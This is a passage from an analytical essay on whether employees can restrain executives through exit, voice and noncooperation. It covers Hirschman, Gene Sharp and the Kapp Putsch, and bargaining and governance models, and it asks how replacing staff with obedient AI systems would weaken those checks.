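These averages include people who never signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who did is probably larger. The Michigan result weakens the case for relying on specialists to restrain an executive. A narrow specialist is hard to replace, which makes *L* high, but a non-compete can rule out the few other firms that want her skill and push *E* below zero. The federal government tried to ban most non-competes in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule before it took effect, and the regulator abandoned its appeal in 2025. State law therefore still decides whether non-competes are enforceable, and California has long refused to enforce them.

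Technology firms often pay staff partly in shares that become theirs over several years. An engineer with $200,000 of unvested shares loses them if she resigns, though her next employer may make up the loss. A foreign worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or change status, so resigning or being sacked for protesting could force her to leave the country. Rival firms may also agree not to recruit one another's employees, as engineers accused Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe of doing in a lawsuit that the companies settled in 2015 for $415 million.

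People who cannot leave have more reason to organize, so barriers to leaving may also encourage collective protest. To have leverage, they still need something to withhold. Hirschman thought a consumer boycott was much like a strike, because people walk away for a time and promise to return if they get what they want. Clark and colleagues similarly count reduced effort as a kind of exit. An engineer with a non-compete and a large block of unvested shares can therefore still put pressure on the firm by working slowly, as long as it needs her to work fast.

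### Barry's and Capasso's objections

The political philosopher Brian Barry (1974) critiqued the book's internal logic at length in *Review Article*. As Clark and colleagues recount it, he complained that Hirschman treats exit and voice as the two sides of a single choice, when people choose both whether to stay or go and whether to speak or keep quiet. An engineer can resign and write to a newspaper, or she can stay and say nothing. If he is right, easier exit does not by definition mean less protest, and researchers have to find out case by case whether it does.

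Barry was right about this, but the theory still holds with his correction. Clark and colleagues used a scheme close to his, in which staying quietly is a separate response, and still derived the result that a credible threat to leave is what makes protest effective. The correction also allows for people who speak out after leaving, as OceanGate's former director did when he complained to the regulator.

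Barry also stressed the problem of getting people to act together, which Freeman and Medoff later thought unions could solve. Hirschman's point that people sometimes enjoy protesting only partly solves this problem, because he could not say in advance when they would. Dowding and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, called the results of later research "somewhat disappointing" for such a perceptive idea. They blamed the theory's apparent simplicity, and wanted researchers to distinguish kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before testing how they are related.

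The philosopher Marianna Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, thinks that exit and voice are too weak a remedy for domination at work, particularly where AI systems recruit and manage staff. As a neo-republican, she holds that a person is unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power over her, even if they never use it. A worker who changes jobs may still be under such power, because the next firm may use similar software and rules. Some job applicants already disguise foreign-sounding names because they expect a system to mark them down. She therefore doubts that a basic income would be enough, since it would help people to leave work without changing who has power there.

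Capasso's main example on voice is the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system, Frank, ranked riders in Italy by reliability. Riders with low scores risked getting less work. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Frank treated riders who cancelled because of a strike or illness the same as those who cancelled for a trivial reason. The court ordered Deliveroo to compensate the unions that had sued, but Capasso notes that the algorithm did not change. She wants workers to have a say in the rules before the firm applies them, which she calls workplace democracy.

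Much of this remedy is a form of voice. Hirschman's definition of voice included collective petitions and public protest, and the Bologna unions used voice when they went to court. Capasso accepts that a real chance of leaving can strengthen voice. Exit can also improve conditions without ending anyone's power over others, as the higher starting pay in Hawaii suggests.

Her argument is harder to answer when the executive no longer needs the staff. Better job offers then help them leave but don't change his mind, as in the game with *L* at zero. A legal right to see how a system works, or to vote on its rules, would still bind him, because it does not depend on his needing anyone. But such rights usually belong to employees, and a firm that has handed most of its work to AI systems would have few employees to use them.

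## Gene Sharp's theory that rulers need obedience

Citizens of a dictatorship often cannot leave, and complaining can land them in prison, so they lose the game of exit and voice. The American political scientist Gene Sharp thought they still had a great deal of power, because rulers, like executives, need other people to carry out their orders. Sharp had spent nine months in prison in the 1950s as a conscientious objector. His book *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) begins with a theory of why nonviolent resistance can work, then lists 198 methods of protest, strike, boycott and obstruction.

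### Where the idea came from

The idea is about four centuries older than Sharp's work. Étienne de La Boétie, later a French magistrate, wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1550, when he was a student. He asked how one man could dominate a whole country, and answered that the people let him. They could free themselves without fighting, he argued, if they stopped supporting the tyrant. He thought they seldom do this because many of them have a small stake in the tyranny. A few favourites profit from the tyrant directly and look after some hundreds of clients, who look after thousands more.

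The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's belief that the government benefits them, that its rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. But he thought a sultan of Egypt could drive unarmed subjects like animals, as long as he led his soldiers by their opinion. Hume's ruler therefore needs his soldiers' cooperation much more than that of his unarmed subjects.

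Sharp began from the same observation as La Boétie. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) reprints a passage in which he argues that a ruler has no more power in his own body and mind than anyone else. The rest must come from outside him, including from his paid "helpers". Extracts from the 1973 book published by the Albert Einstein Institution, which Sharp founded, list six sources of a ruler's power:

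- **Authority** is people's acceptance of the ruler's right to command, so it disappears when they stop accepting it.
- **Human resources** are the people who obey and help him. Their number matters, and so does the way they are organized.
- **Skills and knowledge** are what these people can do that the ruler needs.
- **Intangible factors** are habits of obedience, a shared faith or a sense of mission.
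- **Material resources** are property, money, transport and communications, which people have to operate.
- **Sanctions** are the punishments he can use, which police and soldiers have to inflict.

Sharp argued that rulers who have soldiers shoot people for disobeying still depend on obedience, because the soldiers may refuse. He also argued that punishment produces obedience only in people who fear it. Atack (2016), in *Transformative Nonviolence, Power and Social Change*, explains that on this view even a person threatened with death has a choice, though it may be a terrible one. An army that shoots a train driver for refusing to work still needs someone else to drive the train.

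Sharp gave seven reasons why people obey: habit, fear of punishment, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference to the order (Barnard's "zone of indifference") and lack of self-confidence. A ruler has to rely more on fear when the other reasons weaken. Sharp pointed out in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that when many people refuse to obey, a ruler needs more enforcement but has fewer people willing to carry it out.

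For this to work, many people have to refuse to obey, not just complain, and keep refusing after the punishments start. They also have to be organized, because a ruler can deal with isolated objectors one by one, much as OceanGate dismissed its critics. Sharp therefore valued churches, unions, professional associations and other bodies that can act independently of the government.

Robert Helvey, a former US Army infantry officer and pupil of Sharp's, turned the theory into a tool for planning campaigns. In *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (2004), he called the institutions through which people supply the six sources "pillars of support", among them the police, the armed forces, civil servants, the media, business, workers and religious organizations. Commons Library's *Pillars of Support*, a guide for activists, credits him with describing institutions this way, although Helvey said his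 opening chapters came from Sharp's work.

Helvey thought some pillars would weaken sooner than others. Police officers usually live among the people they are supposed to control. He reports that during the German occupation of Norway, local police warned one family of the exact minute when they would come to make an arrest. Soldiers often live apart from civilians, and in 1988 and 1989 the governments of Burma and China used army units from outside the area to put down protests. Civil servants live on their salaries, so Helvey expected few of them to oppose the government openly until other pillars had clearly weakened. Employees of a firm also live on their salaries, which puts them in much the same position.

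### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920 the German government was disbanding a naval brigade of several thousand men to meet the limits that the Treaty of Versailles had set on its forces. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, objected and sent the brigade to occupy the capital. He wanted to make Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, head of the government. The coup lasted four days, during which one group after another refused to cooperate:

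- On the night of 12 March, the defence minister asked his generals to defend Berlin. Nearly all of them refused to let German soldiers fire on one another, and most of the ministers fled. This refusal helped Kapp.
- On 13 March, the unions took up a call for a general strike. Typists would not type Kapp's proclamations, which delayed his announcement that he was in charge.
- Over the next few days, senior civil servants declined to take his orders. The central bank would not pay out money without the signature of an authorized official, so Kapp had trouble paying his troops.
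- By 15 March, millions of workers were on strike, and Berlin had almost no transport, gas or electricity.
- On 17 March, the capital's security police, who had gone along with the coup, called on Kapp to resign. He gave up and fled, and Lüttwitz went the same day.

Kapp occupied the government buildings but could not govern from them, as Sharp's theory predicts. But other circumstances also favoured the strikers. Lüttwitz acted in a hurry because the government had discovered the plot and removed him from his post, and Kapp arrived with few ministers and no real programme. Many army commanders waited to see who would win. Politicians who had stayed in Berlin negotiated with the plotters and gave them a way to back out. Armed workers also fought soldiers in the Ruhr and elsewhere, so the resistance was not entirely peaceful. We cannot tell whether the strike would have defeated a better-prepared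 coup with the whole army behind it.

The officials who refused also had the law on their side. The legal government had moved to Stuttgart and could punish anyone who had helped Kapp, so a bank official who asked for a proper signature was following the rules. Staff who disobey a chief executive usually have the rules against them.

### Statistics on civil resistance

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to make soldiers and police defect, and campaigns that caused defections were much more likely to win. But roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without defections,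 so a ruler can fall while his security forces stay loyal.

Chenoweth later extended the count to 627 campaigns up to 2019. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the gap in success rates between nonviolent and violent campaigns over the whole period was almost the same as in the earlier count, but since 2010 fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, and about 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth thought nonviolent campaigns were succeeding less often partly because recent movements had been smaller and had relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes and other noncooperation. That fits Sharp's theory, since demonstrators show a government how many people are angry but withhold little that it needs.

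Cause and effect are harder to establish. Soldiers may desert a government because it is already falling. Helvey thought the Serbian army stood aside in October 2000 partly because the opposition was clearly winning and officers wanted a role under the next government. Wide support for a cause may also attract the crowds, win over the soldiers and make violence unnecessary, in which case the cause might have succeeded by other methods too. The data leave out most movements that governments crushed while they were small and, like strike statistics, cases where the opponent gave way early. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* adds that researchers should pay more attention to violence within otherwise nonviolent campaigns. The figures are good evidence that unarmed people can bring down governments, but they do not show how much of the success came from refusing to cooperate.

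### Systems without a single ruler

Brian Martin, who shares Sharp's interest in nonviolence, thinks the theory works best where there is an obvious oppressor. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Martin (1989) imagines factory workers who walk out and start production somewhere else. If they used another person's land, the police would evict them, and their old employer could probably replace them easily. The workers would have withdrawn their consent from the owner, but private property and the labour market would continue as before. Sharp listed 23 kinds of strike but never analysed capitalism as a system of power.

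Bureaucracies are also hard to divide into rulers and subjects, because nearly everyone in them both takes and gives orders. The head of engineering at the heater firm could refuse to release the design, but he could also order his own staff to release it. Independent organizations don't always restrain the powerful either. Martin notes that unions have opposed strikes by their own members and have helped keep women out of men's jobs, sometimes when employers would gladly have hired them at a lower wage.

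Some feminists object to the word "consent" because saying that male domination rests on women's consent seems to make women complicit in it and each woman responsible for ending it. Martin's *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (2010), an entry in the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, adds that the word has an ugly association with rape trials, in which defendants often claim that the woman consented. He suggests "resistance" instead.

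Describing obedience as compliance rather than consent improves the theory without weakening it. A frightened employee who signs a safety record has hardly consented, but her signature is still necessary. Sharp needs to show only that a ruler depends on people's compliance and that they can stop complying. His argument doesn't require that they approve of the ruler or deserve blame for obeying.

Martin's objection about structures is harder to answer. Sharp could count technology as a material resource and bureaucracy as a human resource, but Martin thinks they would remain an afterthought. He defends the theory mainly as a guide to action, because it gives activists something to do, and experienced activists already know how power works where they live. That is a good reason to teach it, but the theory does not help workers judge whether their employer can replace them, which is what they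 most need to know before they strike.

Atack reports a better reply from the Marxist writer John Holloway, who starts from the structure of capitalism and still concludes that rulers depend on the people they rule, because capital depends on labour. But one firm's staff are a small part of all labour, and their employer can hire from the rest. Holloway's conclusion also assumes that only people can supply labour.

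### Aims that need no cooperation

Lipsitz and Kritzer (1975), in *Unconventional Approaches to Conflict Resolution*, examined the limits of Sharp's account of obedience. According to a summary in an online bibliography of civil resistance, they gave examples in which an oppressor does not need the consent of the oppressed to achieve its ends. A ruler who wants to tax farmers needs them to farm, but one who wants their land may prefer them to leave.

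Refusing to cooperate can stop a government that needs the people who refuse, as it did in Norway in 1942. The collaborationist government of Vidkun Quisling ordered teachers to join a Nazi-controlled association, and most of them refused. The police arrested about a thousand, and many had to do forced labour in the Arctic, but the government needed teachers to run the schools and abandoned the plan within the year. The authorities also deported more than 700 Jews from Norway during the occupation, most of whom were murdered. The victims could not stop the deportations by refusing to cooperate, because the deportations did not depend on their cooperation.

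Sharp's defenders can reply, as Martin does to a similar criticism, that the people whose cooperation a ruler needs include his own functionaries, such as police, soldiers and prison guards. Norwegian police carried out many of the arrests of Jews, and if enough of them had refused, the deportations would have been much harder. But this reply places the power with the police rather than the victims, whose lives depended on other people's willingness to refuse, much as Hume's unarmed Egyptians depended on the sultan's soldiers. Sharp's theory is right that no ruler acts alone, but the people a ruler harms may not be among those he needs.

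### Pillars of a firm

Sharp thought his point about obedience also applied at work. In *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, he observes that a factory manager recognizes that he depends on his workers when they leave their machines and the production line stops.

The heater firm's engineers, assembly workers and finance staff are pillars in Helvey's sense. Its supervisors and personnel department do some of the work of police, because they watch the others and carry out dismissals. If the supervisors side with the engineers, the chief executive will struggle to find out who is working slowly. Other pillars are outside the firm, including its bank, its suppliers, the shops that sell the heaters, and the courts.

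Sharp distinguished four ways in which refusal can succeed. Opponents may change their minds, make concessions without being convinced, lose the ability to resist, or cease to exist as an organized group. He thought concessions were the most common. The engineers, too, are more likely to get their six weeks of testing than to convince the chief executive that they were right.

The comparison between a company and a state fails in three ways, most obviously over dismissal. Kapp could not fire Berlin's workers and quickly hire others, but a chief executive can sometimes do something close to that. The replacements may not know the people who refused or owe them anything, somewhat like the army units that Burma and China brought in from elsewhere.

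Staff are also in a weaker position when the executive has legal authority. The German officials could point to a lawful government that had forbidden them to help Kapp, but at the heater firm the chief executive is the lawful authority. If the board dismisses him, he will have no more legal authority than Kapp did. The bank will stop accepting his signature, and staff who ignore him will be following the rules. The board can therefore make the staff's refusal much more effective by backing them, or it can back the executive and help him find replacements.

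Courts enforce that title, with police behind them. If the assembly workers occupy the factory, the owners can usually get a court order to remove them. Sharp recognized that the opponent in a conflict is often a private body backed by the state. His theory still applies, because the order would fail if the police refused to enforce it. But much of the obedience an executive relies on then comes from people who have never worked for him, and the police officers who arrive at the gate have no particular reason to know or care about an unsafe heater.

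Lipsitz and Kritzer's objection can now give a more exact answer than Sharp's general claim. A group's refusal has no direct force against an executive's plan if any one of these conditions holds:

- The plan needs nothing from the group. Workers who strike against the closure of their factory withhold labour that the executive has already decided to do without.
- The executive has an alternative, in Emerson's sense, that arrives in time and costs less than the plan is worth to him.
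- The refusal hurts the group so much faster than it hurts him that they will have to give in first.

The strike in Berlin met none of these conditions. Kapp needed electricity, trains and money within days and could not get them elsewhere, and the strikers could easily hold out that long.

Helvey noticed a version of the second condition in states that own an oil industry, where oil revenue makes the government less dependent on its people for taxes. A firm that earned most of its revenue through AI systems that follow instructions would also depend less on its staff. Some researchers fear that AI could let a small group seize a state for similar reasons.

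People whose refusal doesn't directly affect an executive may still influence someone the executive needs. Sharp called one form of this "political jiu-jitsu", in which harsh treatment of peaceful resisters can turn outsiders, and sometimes the ruler's own supporters, against him. If the heater firm sacks its test manager for refusing to sign the safety record, the shops may stop ordering and the regulator may start asking questions. This works only if the shops and the regulator find out why she was sacked and are willing to act on it.

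## Economic models of executives and the staff who carry out their orders

Sharp asked what a ruler loses when people stop obeying. Economists usually start with what each person gains by obeying, so their models can predict who will hold back and whether the executive will change his plans as a result.

### An agent with agents of his own

When one person does a job for another, the two often want different things, and the one doing the job usually knows more about it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal delegates the job and the agent does it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the best-known account of it in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose the heater firm's chief executive owns every share and wants a company jet that costs $1 million a year. He bears the whole cost, so he will buy it only if it is worth at least $1 million to him. If he sells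 80% of the shares, the jet costs him only $200,000, and he may buy it even though he values it at far less than its price. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares, so he has a reason to accept auditors and other restrictions, which cost money and never prevent all of the waste.

In these models, the chief executive is the shareholders' agent, and the staff are the chief executive's agents. He cannot tell whether the staff need another six weeks for the final drawings, just as the shareholders cannot tell whether the firm needs a jet. The textbook remedy at both levels is to pay a fixed sum plus a share of output. According to *Incentives Between Firms and Within*, James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a cruder contract can do better. It pays a good wage if output reaches some minimum and a much lower one if it doesn't, which is close to an ordinary job with the threat of being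 fired. But both contracts can reward only what the boss can measure, and he can count the heaters his staff produce more easily than the fires they prevent.

An engineer who deliberately works slowly hinders the chief executive, but she may help the shareholders if he is pursuing something they would not want. An AI system that follows instructions would not stall in this way, although he would still have to check its work for mistakes. The shareholders would still face the risk that he acts against their interests, and they would lose whatever protection the staff's resistance had given them.

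Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that boards protect shareholders less than economists had assumed. Directors are supposed to bargain with the chief executive over his pay, but he influences whether they keep their seats, they often like him, and the money is mostly not theirs. He therefore gets more than a hard bargain would give him. In this managerial power theory, the main limit on pay is outrage. Directors do not want to look foolish to investors and the press, so they hold pay down or hide part of it in pensions and deferred payments. The economist Kevin Murphy objected that pay had soared while boards were becoming more independent.

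Staff play almost no part in this dispute. The heater firm's loaders may be furious about the chief executive's bonus, but their anger limits the bonus only if the directors or the press learn of it. Replacing the loaders with machines would leave this limit about the same.

### Knowledge and access

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority explains how a subordinate can make most of the decisions without the formal right to make them. The boss and the subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Because some projects would be disasters, a boss who has learned nothing would rather not guess. The boss approves what an informed subordinate proposes, or does nothing if the subordinate has learned nothing either.

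Suppose the chief executive has a 30% chance of learning enough to choose a new heater himself, and the head of engineering has an 80% chance. The chief executive chooses in 30% of cases. In another 56% (80% of the remaining 70%), only the engineer knows enough, so he approves her proposal. In the other 14%, nothing happens. If his favourite design is worth 100 to him, any other is worth nothing, and she favours the same one half the time, he can expect 58. He could study the designs harder, but she would then expect him to overrule her more often and would do less research. A boss with too many departments to watch may therefore get more ideas from each of them.

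If an AI adviser raised the executive's chance of knowing enough from 30% to 90%, the share of decisions that fell to his staff member would drop from 56% to 8%, even before she lost interest in doing the research. An AI system does not lose interest when he overrules it, so he can check its proposals as closely as he likes. But if he approves them without checking, real authority passes in practice to whoever set the system's instructions.

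Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), explained how employees come to have knowledge that is hard to replace. Earlier economists had traced power inside firms to ownership, because an owner can shut other people out of a factory. Rajan and Zingales added access, which is the ability to work with a critical resource such as a machine, an idea or a talented person. An engineer who has spent five years on a firm's heating element doesn't own it, but she knows things about it that nobody outside the firm does, and she can leave with that knowledge. The owner controls how much of this power employees gain by choosing how many of them get access. If he lets only one engineer work on the element, she will have a lot of power over him. If he lets in ten, he can do without any one of them, but each will expect a smaller reward and have less reason to specialize.

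With an AI system he may avoid this choice. He can give it all the firm's drawings without leaving anyone with knowledge they could take elsewhere, as long as the firm keeps its records in a form another system could use. The access that matters would then belong to the administrator who holds the passwords and the supplier who runs the model.

### Bargaining inside the firm

An employee whose knowledge the firm needs can ask to be paid for it. *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) calculates how much the employee would get if neither side could commit to a wage in advance. In the model, either side can renegotiate the wage or walk away until production starts, and the firm cannot train a replacement in time. In each negotiation, the two sides split equally whatever they gain by staying together.

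Suppose one engineer adds 100 to the firm's income and could earn nothing elsewhere. If she and the firm split that gain equally, she gets 50. If a machine could supply 80 of the 100 without her, she adds only 20 and gets 10. The firm's share rises from 50 to 90 even if it never switches the machine on, so it would pay up to 40 for a machine that adds nothing to its output.

Most engineers could earn something elsewhere. If an engineer has an outside offer of 30 and the firm has no machine, her work adds 100 and she gets 65, which is her offer of 30 plus half of the remaining 70. Once the firm has the machine, she adds only 20, which is less than she could earn elsewhere, so she and the firm have no gain to share and she leaves.

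An engineer can also use her bargaining power to get things other than pay. If six weeks of testing would cost the firm 30, an engineer who could get 50 in pay might offer to accept 20 in exchange for the tests. An engineer who could get only 10 couldn't give up enough pay to cover the cost.

With several employees, each departure changes the next negotiation. If one of two engineers leaves, the firm loses her output and must also pay the other one more, because it now needs him more. Staff may gain from bargaining as one body, but only if the firm has more to fear from losing everyone than from losing them singly. Suppose two engineers each add 100, neither has another offer, and the machine can again do 80% of each one's work. Stole and Zwiebel's rule then gives each engineer:

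| | Bargaining separately | Bargaining together |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 50 | 50 |
| A machine that needs an engineer to run it | 37 | 50 |
| A machine that runs without them | 10 | 10 |

In the middle case, either engineer could run the machine alone and produce 180, so the firm can tell each that it still has the other. But if both walk out, the firm loses all 200, so by bargaining together they can get half of that, as much as they had before the machine arrived. When the machine runs without them, the firm loses only 40 in a joint walkout, and a union doesn't help them. The result depends less on how much of the work the machine does than on whether the firm still needs at least one person.

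A union can even make staff worse off. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) gives an example of two employees who produce 6 together. If one alone could produce 4, the firm keeps 3⅓ when it bargains with them separately and 3 when it bargains with a union. If one alone could produce 2, the firm keeps 2⅔ when it bargains separately and 3 with a union, so it prefers the union and the staff get less. When employees depend heavily on each other, each can threaten to stop most of the work by leaving, and a union combines those threats into one.

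The model also implies that firms hire more people than they need. In another of the 1993 examples, the first employee adds 6, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. A firm with one employee pays her 4 and keeps 2. If it hires both, it pays each of them 2⅓ and keeps 2⅓, because it loses less if either one leaves. An idle machine that can do the work also makes an employee easier to lose, and the firm doesn't have to pay it a salary.

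Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, corrected an error in the theory. They showed that when a firm negotiates with employees one after another, as in the game Stole and Zwiebel described, those who go first get more. The firm resists their demands less because a dollar paid to an early employee lowers what it will have to pay the later ones. The split is equal if an employee who rejects an offer instead goes to the back of the queue. Without that rule, the firm and the employees at the back of the queue get less than they would under an equal split. The sums above for two people who bargain separately assume an equal split, while those for one engineer are the same either way.

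The firm pays the machine no wage, but a supplier with no rivals might demand payment. If both engineers have left and the firm cannot produce without the machine, the supplier could get half of the 160 that the machine brings in.

### When the executive has to win over the people who do the work

Staff can also influence a decision when they are visibly harder to motivate for one plan than for another. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, modelled a firm with a decision-maker, who knows which project the evidence favours, and an implementer, who may not. Both prefer some projects to others, and a decision-maker who wants his project to succeed must consider how well the implementer will carry it out.

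Here is an example with invented numbers. The chief executive can launch the heater now or wait for the tests. He values a successful early launch at 130 and a successful later one at 100, because he likes to be first. A plan succeeds 80% of the time if it fits the evidence and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Anyone who dislikes a plan works on it half-heartedly, which cuts its chance of success by a quarter.

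When the evidence favours waiting, the chief executive's choice depends on his head of engineering. If she shares his taste for speed, an early launch is worth 65 to him (50% of 130) and waiting is worth 60 (60% of 100), so he launches early. If she is cautious, an early launch is worth about 49 and waiting is worth 80, so he waits. When the evidence favours an early launch, he launches early with either engineer, but the cautious engineer's lack of enthusiasm lowers the chance of success from 80% to 60%. If the evidence favours each option equally often, the firm succeeds 70% of the time with the cautious engineer and 65% with the eager one.

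Her caution also makes his orders more believable. Other staff know that he would gain little by ordering a premature launch over her reluctance, so when he orders a launch, they can infer that the evidence supports it. But the benefits of dissent outweigh its drawbacks only when the boss's favourite plan is wrong fairly often. With these numbers, an eager engineer is better for the firm if the evidence favours speed more than 60% of the time.

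The chief executive prefers the eager engineer even when the cautious one is better for the firm. His expected payoff is 84.5 with the eager engineer and 79 with the cautious one, because the successes he gets with the eager one are of the kind he likes. If he chooses his own staff, he will tend to pick people who restrain him less. A board can preserve that restraint by keeping managers who were there before him. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) counts such managers as independent and links their presence to higher profits.

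Suppose a machine that works equally well on every plan replaces the engineer. When the evidence favours waiting, an early launch is now worth 65 to the chief executive and waiting is worth 80, so he waits. The firm succeeds 80% of the time, which is better than with either engineer, because the machine neither encourages his preference for an early launch nor works less hard when he is right. If he values an early launch at 170, however, launching against the evidence is worth 85 with the machine and only 64 with the cautious engineer, so he would launch with the machine but wait if he had to rely on her. His success rate with the machine falls to 65%. An executive with a mild prejudice may therefore decide well with an obedient implementer, but one with a strong prejudice needs someone who resists him.

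### Managers who expect to inherit the firm

A chief executive and his deputy may agree on every plan but value the firm's future differently, because she will be there longer. *The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2009) models a chief executive who is about to retire, cares only about himself, and can pocket any money he does not invest. His deputy, who will take over next year, will make the effort to learn the business now only if she expects him to leave her one worth running.

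Suppose a firm makes 100 this year if the executive's subordinate makes an effort and 60 if she doesn't, and she will make the effort only if he leaves 20 invested. He can take 60 and leave nothing, or take 80 and leave 20, so he invests. She has not asked him for anything or organized anyone. Acharya and colleagues call this "an uncoordinated, even implicit, strike" and note that protesting would probably get her fired.

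The restraint works best when the chief executive and his subordinate both contribute a good deal. If he did nearly everything himself, and the firm made 90 without her effort, he would take the 90. If he contributed almost nothing, she would have little reason to learn his job, since the knowledge would earn her little. The restraint is also weaker in a small firm during a bad slump, when her lost effort costs him less.

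The deputy must also expect the promotion and have something to lose by going elsewhere. In the game based on Hirschman's theory, an engineer with good offers from other firms was more likely to get her way. Here good offers weaken the restraint, because a deputy who can move without loss does not care what the chief executive leaves behind. Acharya and colleagues checked whether deputies can expect promotion, using data on large American companies from 1992 onwards. Nearly 80% of new chief executives had been among the firm's other top four executives the year before. But those executives were on average only four years younger than their boss, so many of them would not be thinking far ahead either.

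Acharya and colleagues then added outside shareholders who can threaten to seize the firm's assets but cannot control what the chief executive does with them. He can raise part of the cost of new investment from them, so he invests more than he would to satisfy his deputy alone. Shareholders also benefit from the deputy's presence, because she can see whether he has made the investment he promised. If only the shareholders restrained him, he would pay them what he owed and sell off the rest, and the firm would not survive a second period.

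If a machine takes the deputy's place, the model predicts that the firm will collapse more or less immediately. The machine brings in the full 100 whether or not the firm has a future, so the chief executive has no reason to leave anything behind to motivate it. This prediction comes from extreme assumptions, and most real chief executives are more constrained. They own shares, worry about their reputations, and answer to boards that can replace them before they retire. A founder who wants to leave the firm to his children would invest even without a deputy. But the restraint that deputies provide may begin to weaken before any machine replaces them, since a manager who believes she will never be promoted has less reason to learn the job.

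### A chief executive who can ask a machine instead of the board

If staff restrain executives less, boards will matter more, but AI may weaken boards too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, models a chief executive who finds possible deals but cannot always judge them. Directors can give him good advice, but asking for it reveals that he could not judge the deal himself. In the version without AI, a chief executive who could not judge his first deal has a one in three chance of being able to judge the next, while a newcomer has an even chance. A tough board would therefore replace him, so he may not ask. Shareholders who want him to consult the board have to choose directors friendly enough not to use everything he tells them against him.

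Suppose an executive earns a bonus of 50 for a good decision and values keeping his job at 100. On a deal he cannot judge, he gets no bonus without advice, and the board's advice works 80% of the time. Asking the board is therefore worth 40 to him in expected bonus, and he will ask as long as doing so carries less than a 40% risk of losing his job. Suppose he also has an AI adviser that is right half the time and that he can consult in private. Asking the board then adds only 15 to his expected bonus, so he will ask only if the risk is below 15%. If the risk is higher, shareholders who still want him to ask the board have to appoint directors who are less likely to fire him.

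These calculations hold the bonus constant. In Ferreira and Li's full model, pay also falls, because a chief executive who is less likely to lose his job needs less money to keep working, and he ends up no better off. Shareholders lose if AI merely substitutes for the board's advice. They may gain overall if it makes the chief executive better at judging deals himself, but the board still becomes friendlier. Directors' own use of AI only softens the effect, unless it helps them much more than it helps him. Ferreira, writing for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, thinks that unlikely, since chief executives use AI daily and most independent directors work part-time.

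The result depends on the AI adviser being worse than the board, because once it is better, the chief executive never asks the directors. It also depends on his being able to keep a deal to himself. That is plausible while he is still considering the idea, but many boards have to approve large acquisitions, so they would eventually hear about those. By then he may have settled the price and decided how to present the deal.

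Ferreira and Li also leave out the staff, who can tell directors what the chief executive has not. At the heater firm, a finance director who thinks an acquisition is a mistake can tell the chair of the board. If an AI system does the valuation instead, only the chief executive may know that it first advised against the deal and that he had it redo the work with more optimistic assumptions. A board could require the firm to keep every version of a valuation and let directors read them. A director who thought to look could then learn what the finance director might have volunteered.

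## How easily staff can be replaced: the laws of derived demand

In Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining model, an engineer loses most of her pay when a machine can do 80% of her work, but the model takes the 80% as given. An older theory explains what makes a group of workers easy or hard to replace. Firms want labour only because customers want what it produces, so economists call the demand for labour a derived demand.

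Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), worked out the theory by imagining a strike of plasterers. Builders can pay plasterers no more than the price of a house minus its other costs. Suppose a house sells for £300 and everything except plastering costs £270, which leaves up to £30 for the plasterers. If a strike cuts the number of new houses, buyers may bid the price up to £310. Bricklayers with no other work may accept lower wages, which cuts the other costs to £260. Builders could then pay the plasterers up to £50.

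John Hicks turned Marshall's conditions into algebra in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). The results, the Hicks-Marshall laws, concern the wage elasticity of labour demand, which is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by 1%. A high elasticity puts workers in a weak position, because each gain in pay costs them many jobs. The elasticity is higher when:

- employers can easily replace the workers with machines or other people, so workers with a rare skill can ask for more
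- customers easily give up the product when its price rises, so workers gain from making something people will not do without
- wages are a large part of total costs, so a small group can often win a large raise that barely affects the price
- employers can buy more of the other inputs without driving up their price, so workers gain when the machines that might replace them are scarce

Other demands that cost the firm money have similar effects. If the heater firm's engineers insist on tests that make each of them 10% more expensive to employ, the firm has about as much reason to cut their jobs as if they had asked for a 10% raise. A refusal on principle has no equivalent raise, but the laws still help predict how much it would cost to replace the people who refuse.

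### A formula for workers' bargaining position

Suppose that doubling every input doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale, and that employers can buy as much capital as they want at the going price. Then:

wage elasticity of labour demand = (1 − *s*)σ + *s*η

Here *s* is labour's share of costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. The elasticity of product demand, η, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Angrist's lecture notes *Labor Demand* (2024) describe constant returns as a stand-in for the long run, when a firm has time to copy its whole production process.

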